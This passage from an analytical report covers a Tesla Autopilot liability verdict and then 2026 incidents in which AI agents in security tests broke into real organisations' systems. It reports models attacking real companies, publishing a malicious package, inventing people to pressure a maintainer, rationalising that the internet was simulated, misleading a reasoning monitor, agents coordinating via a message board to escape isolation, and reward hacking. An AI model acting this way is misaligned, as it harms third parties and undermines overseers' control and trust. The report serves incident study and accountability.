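In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

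Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still asking the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The punitive damages are probably the most vulnerable part. In 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff in a similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*, seek punitive damages, reasoning that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. Tesla also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

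Bloom told jurors that they could use evidence of earlier Autopilot crashes to judge what Tesla knew, but not to infer that a defect had caused those crashes or that their circumstances were similar. This limit is fair to a defendant, because jurors can't investigate dozens of other collisions. But it meant the jury couldn't use the crashes as NHTSA had, and had to base its finding of a defect mainly on expert testimony and the facts of one collision.

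### What 33% of the fault means

The jury's percentages determine how much of the compensation Tesla has to pay, not how much safer a different design would have been. Suppose that an attentive driver would certainly have avoided the Key Largo crash, and that a better design would have prevented it with probability p. Changing the driver first removes the whole crash, which leaves nothing to attribute to the design. Changing the design first attributes p to the design and 1 − p to the driver. Averaging over the two orders, as in the earlier example of models A and B, gives:

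Tesla's share = p/2

Driver's share = 1 − p/2

By this method, a 33% share for Tesla means that a better design had a 66% chance of preventing the crash. That figure is believable, but nothing suggests the jurors calculated this way. They may have been comparing how badly Tesla and McGee behaved.

The formula also caps Tesla's share of the fault at 50% if an attentive driver could always have avoided the crash, even if a better design would have prevented every such crash. Supervised systems rely on an attentive driver to step in, so the formula will tend to put most of the fault on the user.

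The percentage of fault assigned for one crash also doesn't measure how many crashes a change could prevent. McGee could have prevented one collision by behaving better, but better attention checks could prevent crashes in two million cars. NHTSA was right to concentrate on the checks, and would have been even if the jury had put 90% of the fault on McGee.

The amount Tesla owes depends much more on the punitive damages, which make up 82% of the total, than on the split. Manufacturers told the appeals court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such liability rewards safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A company might respond to such liability by monitoring drivers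 better, or by withdrawing a feature that prevents more crashes than it causes.

### Crash rates per mile

Tesla's best argument is that Autopilot prevents crashes. It told the court that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers while enhancing safety for countless others". If Autopilot prevents many ordinary crashes, it could be worth having despite a few hundred caused partly by complacency. Tesla has published figures that purport to show far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without it.

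Those figures don't settle whether Autopilot makes driving safer, because people use it mostly where driving is safest. Suppose that cars crash 0.25 times per million miles on highways and once per million miles on other roads, and that Autopilot makes no difference on either. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways but only 30% of other miles are, the crash rates per million miles are 0.325 with Autopilot and 0.775 without it. Autopilot then appears 2.4 times as safe even though it has no effect. Differences in weather, drivers and the age of the cars can distort the comparison further.

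Tesla's figures typically cover crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's rate with a national rate for all police-reported crashes would make its cars look more than five times as safe for that reason alone. A comparison between Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids this error if Tesla counts both in the same way.

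Tesla could test a stricter attention check fairly by sending it over the internet to a random half of its cars first and comparing crashes per mile in the two halves. The comparison should include miles driven with Autopilot off, since drivers annoyed by the stricter check may stop using Autopilot and crash without it. With about two million cars, even a modest difference would probably show within a year.

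Tesla's mileage figures also would not address NHTSA's criticism, even if they were perfectly accurate. They compare driving with Autopilot to driving without it, while NHTSA's criticism was that Tesla could have supervised its drivers better. Autopilot could save lives overall and still cause deaths that stricter checks on drivers would have prevented.

### Why AI agents are harder to pool

NHTSA has advantages that investigators of AI agents mostly lack. It can order a company to hand over logs, demand comparable data from competitors and press for a recall. Its reporting order covers crashes in which an airbag deployed but nobody was hurt, whereas the EU's reporting duty for AI models is limited to serious incidents. Cars also make millions of similar trips, so investigators could find 211 frontal collisions to compare. AI failures are harder to compare because the same disposition might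 contribute to incidents as different as an agent deleting a database and a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager.

Pooling the crashes was also slow. Tesla filed its recall 28 months after NHTSA opened its first inquiry, and some of the crashes dated back to early 2018. The delay mattered less for Autopilot than it would for a language model, because the same pattern appeared across all of Tesla's car models and hardware versions. A developer may replace a language model before a similar investigation is half finished, and the findings may not apply to its successor.

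Pooling also requires a record of which system was involved. NHTSA knew the make and model of every car it examined, but outsiders can't add the Cost Explorer outage to any language model's record because Amazon never named the model behind Kiro.

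## The test environment blamed, then the model: Anthropic's 2026 security-test breaches

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. It first attributed the breaches mainly to a mistake in the test environment. Six weeks later, after replaying the recorded situations many times, it concluded that the models' own tendencies had also contributed. Anthropic had only seven runs to study, whereas NHTSA had needed hundreds of crashes to find causes beyond driver inattention. But Anthropic also had full transcripts and could rerun the models from a particular moment, changing one thing at a time.

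The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information (the flag). Irregular, an Israeli security company, supplied the test environments. Because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products. They still had their usual safety training.

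### The July explanation

Anthropic checked its own tests because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic and Irregular hadn't noticed, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

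The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. An unnamed research model attacked a company's systems, realised that they were not part of the exercise and stopped.

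Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had no reason to expect internet access and had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the simulation. Their instructions were also to attack, with no limits on where they could look for the flag.

This explanation did not fit Opus 4.7, which had recognised that a company was real and attacked it anyway. Anthropic also conceded that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have. To establish what the models believed, Anthropic had relied on their written reasoning, which is the same kind of evidence as the PocketOS agent's confession, although this time it made the model look better.

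### A test with the internet left on deliberately

Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed misconduct by Mythos 5 in a test. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest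 example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models never did so in 44 runs. A gap this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused the accounts and files it left behind. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort. The comparison is good reason to suspect Mythos 5 but gives no reliable estimate of how often it goes out of bounds.

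AISI made mistakes of its own. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online, which the law firm Pinsent Masons notes is one of five possible factors in AISI's technical report. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so AISI concluded the faulty prompts did not fully explain the behaviour. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

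### Anthropic revises its explanation

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it did not believe the incidents "represent operational issues alone". It still blamed a failure of operational security, but also identified two alignment failures. The first was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

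Anthropic still thought that the false statement about internet access might have led the models to question whether the systems they saw were real, and that the shared company name had made the limits of the exercise harder to see. It asked outside testers to check that every challenge is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). Instructions also make later failures easier to attribute. If a model goes online after being told falsely that it has no access, confusion could explain its behavior, but an instruction still applies when somebody has misconfigured the network.

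Anthropic also suspected that flaws in its training had contributed to the breaches. Some training tasks let a model score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, and that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems in simulations. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

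### Replaying the recorded runs

On 9 September, Anthropic published a full assessment of the models' behaviour. It added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. The July search had missed it, and Anthropic found it only while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent non-profit that assesses AI risks. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude examined more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

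Anthropic also withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, writing that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed. In controlled reruns to test the claim, its researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen moment, edited the evidence the model could see, and let it continue. An AI grader recorded whether the model went ahead with the harmful action.

The method has two main weaknesses. The model starts with everything it did before the cut, so it may just be continuing a course it had already begun. Anthropic also used a Claude model to simulate some responses from outside systems, and the simulations can't perfectly match the originals. Because it relied on AI graders, Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates.

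### Mythos 5 and the evidence that the internet was real

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model had only volunteered remarks. But the original model did often remark on the subject, describing what it saw as simulated in 72% of its actions.

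Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

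The best test of the July explanation was an experiment in which Anthropic edited the output to look more real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the edit. If a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation had caused its behaviour, casting doubt on that belief should have made it hold back more often.

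When Anthropic added a line to the output saying that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The distinction between real and simulated therefore did affect its behaviour, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. A cautious person would not have attacked the target without being nearly certain that it was fake.

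Anthropic suspected that the model kept going partly because it had already started. It tested this by inserting a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task:

| Model turns between the reminder and the harmful action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. Operators who state the limits once and then leave an agent to work for a day may therefore get much less protection than they would expect from a short test.

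Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 believed its own statements that its environment was simulated. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly made this claim, tools that translate its internal activity into words gave a signal meaning "this is real". Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce false output, and it found nothing to show that the model knew it was being misleading. But the fault lies partly with the model whether it was deceiving an observer or had convinced itself of something convenient, because either disposition could appear in another operator's system.

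The model's explanation also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads an agent's reasoning along with its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it took the references to a simulation to mean that the activity was permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic had made the same mistake in July, when it accepted the model's stated belief as the reason for its behaviour.

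### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for "cautious optimism". It wrote that the behaviour was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three isolated incidents could not establish this. The reruns justified the warning. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the research model recognised a real company, allowing it up to ten further actions. The model stopped, as it had in the original run, in only 5.5% of the attempts, or about one in 18.

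The evidence did affect whether the model stopped. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. But mostly, a lucky outcome had made the research model look more cautious than it was.

The 5.5% figure also does not show how long the attack would otherwise have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further block of ten actions, the odds of it stopping within 120 actions would have been about even. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely after failing to stop once. Anthropic did not know which was more likely.

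The research model had also investigated whether the internet it was using was real, and wrongly concluded that it was simulated. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence it gathered pointed to the real internet, but it had interpreted only 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed its deliberations, it reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

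Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. Because the site was reachable and had the right name, the model apparently assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

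Anthropic reran the transcript with different information added. A registration record showing that the company was several years old made no difference, and the model still interacted with the company's systems in about two-thirds of reruns. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those interactions were limited to reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

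So better instructions would probably have prevented this attack, which supports the view that the set-up was at fault. But Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. It tended to assume it had permission, and other operators may not think to prohibit everything they don't want it to do.

### Other models in the same situations

Anthropic also placed other models at the critical moment in each of the three transcripts and let them take one turn. This is the comparison Kelley called consensus, which seldom exists for an AI failure. The table gives approximate figures for how often each model declined to go ahead:

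| Model continuing the run | From Mythos 5's transcript | From the research model's transcript | From Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model originally involved | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 25% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The results differ widely, so the situations did not force every model to attack. A single ranking could also mislead, because Opus 5 always held back in Mythos 5's situation but almost never did in the research model's. Someone who had tested it only on Mythos 5's transcript would have thought the problem was solved.

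One turn from the middle of another model's run says little about how a model would behave from the start, so Anthropic also built complete simulated exercises. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside its stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, a figure that comes from this simulation and not from the recorded incidents. In another set of scenarios, involving ordinary software work, Anthropic counted attempts to get out of the test environment without permission:

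| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag simulation | Attempt to leave the test environment during software work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in all its replications. Mythos 5 was worst in the capture-the-flag simulation, but Anthropic's own chart shows Sonnet 4.6 leaving the test environment more often than Mythos 5. In a third scenario, none of the production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, so the results did not distinguish between them.

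The rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they called these environments simulated. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had described at least part of the situation as fake, so the 82% doesn't measure how often it would attack real targets. Its actions in the original incident would still count against it. The behaviour appeared when a task was impossible or permission was unclear, and Anthropic doesn't know how often either happens in ordinary use.

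The results explain how a strong disposition can look like bad luck. Only seven of 481 million transcripts were harmful runs, about one in 69 million, because models rarely had both accidental internet access and no obvious way to finish their task. In reruns of Mythos 5's situation, the model went ahead on the next turn about 77% of the time.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It tested models in 12 scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning, with a grader scoring each run from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, worse than Mythos 5, even though they did severe harm far less often in the capture-the-flag simulation. Biased reasoning therefore can't fully explain the severe harm. Mythos 5 may have been more willing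 to act on its biased reasoning, or better at carrying out an attack.

If training had directly rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common, but graders found mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in the process. Anthropic also found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that it was in a simulation. It was in a simulation in those cases, and Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, but in the tasks where the excuse was most common, Opus 5 used it slightly more often than Mythos 5 at the end of training and later behaved better.

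The most informative finding is that Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5 before release. The first was trained on tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, such as by accepting that it can't complete an impossible task. The second was not, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

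Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less well aligned. When it later continued training from an intermediate version with a broader set of such tasks, the average biased-reasoning score was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. As in the selection model, users could notice the riskier version's advantage every day, while its disadvantage was too small for the available tests to detect. Here the developer made the choice, before any customer could blame the wrong cause.

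### The case for blaming the configuration

Irregular continued to blame the configuration. In London on 3 November 2026, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that "isolation guards were not set up as they were intended". According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, not to models subverting safeguards. He said the fix was straightforward and had taken less than a day.

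Much of the evidence supports him. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Its models did not break out of anything, and they ran without safeguards by design. Anthropic later tested the filters used in its public products and found that they would have blocked the three main incidents, triggering almost as soon as they processed the instructions.

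The tests also gave the models no proper way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's scaffold kept the command to quit from working. The model tried again seven times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working exit and a promise of no penalty, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. Once it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. A working exit could therefore have prevented at least some of the harm without any change to the models.

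Irregular can also point out that other developers' models did the same thing. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which a fictional target's name matched a real domain and the model exploited the real website. This closely resembles what Opus 4.7 did. Willison also reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May. On Kelley's test, similar behavior across developers' models points to the setting as the cause.

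The models may still have differed in how prone they were to fail. To compare them fairly, we would need to know how many misconfigured runs each model went through, and even then the models faced different exercises. In its reruns, Anthropic avoided this problem by giving several models the same history, and it found large differences between them.

Lahav's explanation accounts for how the models reached the internet, but not for what they did there. Mythos 5 also went far beyond its task in AISI's test, where no faulty isolation had let it online. Changing either the model or the test environment would have prevented harm. In the capture-the-flag simulation, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would have avoided about 60% of the runs with severe harm, while sealing the network in the real tests would have avoided every breach. Both were contributing causes, as with the invented models A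 and B.

Developers pay Irregular to contain their models safely, which gives it a reason to keep the explanation narrow. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that in August Irregular emphasised that this had not been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The Record observed that Irregular's account covered only the case of the matching names, which Irregular put down to "human oversight". That case is the easiest to attribute to the test environment. The incident involving Mythos 5's package most needed explaining, because it had nothing to do with a confusing name.

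But the developers also had a motive to blame Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all named its test environment in their disclosures. Competing developers can all blame a shared supplier for their models' failures. Anthropic's September assessment deserves more trust because it went against that motive. Its finding that newer models behave better serves the company's commercial interests, though, so others should check it.

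Press coverage did not always follow the revision. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a report on the September assessment, said that "The cause was not a model deciding to break out" and quoted Anthropic on the misconfiguration. This is accurate, but someone who read only that explanation would be left with roughly the July view. Martin, an editor at Recorded Future News, had contrasted OpenAI's "genuine sandbox escape" at Hugging Face with incidents caused by Irregular's misconfiguration. That contrast helps in judging how well a model was contained, but judging its disposition depends on whether it attacked systems it had good reason to think were real, which it can do whether it broke out or gained access through a misconfiguration.

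### METR's investigation

Anthropic investigated its own models, and Claude did much of the searching and grading, so the company has agreed to let METR independently investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

METR had argued for this kind of inquiry after the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to establish what the agents did, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and how training and deployment conditions produced their motives. METR says investigators need to be able to run the models and analyse training data to do this. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't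 mention training data, which METR would need in order to look for the root cause that Anthropic could not find.

METR appears not to have published its findings on the incidents by early November 2026. Its 5 November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear. Anthropic has released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check Anthropic's interpretation of what the model wrote. They would also need access to Mythos 5 without its cyber filters to repeat the reruns, and Anthropic gives that access only to selected partners.

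## Chance and circumstance blamed: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI was testing them without the filters that block hacking in its products, so that it could measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. About 95% of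 the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

### Two months of warnings

Agents had been acting outside their limits since at least May. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but no internet access. The agent tried to get online anyway and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the notes amounted to a message board. By 26 May, agents had got onto the internet.

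OpenAI noticed some of this at the time:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
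| 4–5 July | Agent activity knocked out an internal software service, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt and patched the service, and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |

The July repairs were sensible security work, though they changed only what the agents could reach. OpenAI promptly reported the flaw to the service's supplier, but it describes no attempt at that point to find out why agents with a narrow task had taken over an internal service, or whether they would do it again. Agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

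This mistake is easy to make during a hacking test. An agent's job in an ExploitGym run is to attack something, so anyone who sees it attacking a network already has an explanation. Responders connected the message board to the run on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or grasp its significance in early July. The company has since started writing rules on which model behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a run.

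The delay may also have made the models worse. OpenAI had trained the prototype during the weeks when its agents could reach the message board and the internet. In the selection model, misplaced blame leaves a bad disposition unchanged, but here training could have been strengthening it while OpenAI repaired its infrastructure.

### The case for circumstance

OpenAI described the attack as misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it listed were impossible tasks in ExploitGym, the models' persistence over long periods, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Only the impossible tasks came purely from the setting, because OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and the agents wrote the messages.

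The impossible tasks did matter a great deal. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Comparing the two groups task for task gives:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other. Part of that gap may reflect the extra time agents spent on unsolved tasks, since they rarely gave up. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

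The scaffold and instructions mattered too. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the scaffold and system prompt from OpenAI's products. This is good evidence that ordinary customers face much less risk than the attack might suggest. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it changed the scaffold and the prompt together.

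How reassuring the 100-fold reduction is depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI's description doesn't give. A starting rate of 20% would fall to one compromise in 500 such runs, and a rate of 0.1% would fall to one in 100,000. Operators who build their own scaffold and write their own system prompt may not get the full reduction. The experiment changed the setting but not the model, so it can't show how much a better model would have helped.

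### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's strongest evidence for a disposition came from its training records. It reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed systems outside their task more and more often, particularly when the tools they were meant to use were missing or broken.

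Training sometimes rewarded the agents for getting around restrictions. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but its interface couldn't set one. It took control of more of the system than it was supposed to have, changed the time and was also rewarded.

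Such cases can shape a model even if they are uncommon. Suppose 2% of training tasks can't be solved as intended, and out-of-bounds methods succeed on 30% of those. An agent that uses these methods would earn a reward on an extra 0.6% of all tasks compared with one that stops when the intended approach fails. This advantage is small but consistent, unless the developer detects and penalises the methods. A developer watching the overall score would see it rise by 0.6 percentage points, which would look like progress.

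These findings deserve some extra trust because OpenAI had a commercial reason not to publish them. However, they do not prove that the rewards caused the attack. A behaviour can become more common during training because the model is becoming more capable, and OpenAI was searching for behaviour it already knew about. A better test would be to train a second copy of the model without the faulty rewards and see whether it still joined the message board.

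OpenAI nevertheless changed its public explanation. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said the main lesson was that model security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI later wrote that it had at first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue" and now attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Anthropic revised its explanation of its own breaches in the same direction that summer.

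### Rare for one agent, likely for thousands

Calling a behavior rare can be misleading when a test includes many agents, even if the behavior is rare for each one. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, 30,000 agents would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The outcome then depended on how the other agents responded, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in.

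The board itself probably didn't arise by chance. OpenAI had wiped the earlier messages when it rebuilt the service, but on 8 July, the day after tests restarted, agents set up two new boards about six hours apart. The agent that started the more popular one didn't know about the other. The conditions OpenAI listed weren't unusual either. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% can't be solved by the intended route.

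One agent's reasoning, quoted by Wijk and colleagues, combines both explanations. The agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task and the other agents were circumstances, but treating them as good enough reasons to attack an outside company reflects the model's disposition. Written reasoning can mislead, as Anthropic's reruns showed, but in this case the agents did what they wrote they would do.

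The situation didn't compel the agents. At least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and obeyed when a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. The agents could therefore respect a limit, though Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what they did.

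### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations fit together if the failure rate has two parts. Let c be the chance that a run contains the triggering conditions and d the chance that the model goes out of bounds when it does:

Failure rate = c × d

OpenAI's claim of a rare confluence concerns c, the chance that the circumstances arise, while its findings about training concern d, the chance that the model fails when they do. If c is 1 in 10,000 and d is 90%, there will be nine failures per 100,000 runs. Cutting either to a tenth leaves about one. OpenAI can reduce c in its own laboratory by removing impossible tasks and isolating its agents better. Those changes don't protect another operator whose tasks are also blocked, because the model they use still has the same d.

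If circumstance caused nearly all of the behavior, OpenAI's next model should stay within bounds once the company has repaired its test environment. If training taught the models to get around obstacles, a similarly trained successor should do so again on different tasks, through whatever gaps remain.

The evidence so far favours the second prediction. The agents that went out of bounds in May were handling spreadsheets and protein data, not ExploitGym. On 19 July, an internal model with different final training regained administrator access to OpenAI's software service, although it used material left by earlier agents. On 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which summarises California's complaint. OpenAI had already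 strengthened its security by then.

The September escape is also evidence that the environment was weak, since a properly sealed one would have held the agent whatever its disposition. California alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. Under OpenAI's August plan, teams that receive such an alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

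Other developers' experience makes the behaviour look less exceptional. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents did things their users hadn't wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. The count mixes serious and minor incidents and gives no rate per run, but it suggests that such behaviour doesn't require an extraordinary coincidence. Researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

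### The limits of the outside investigation

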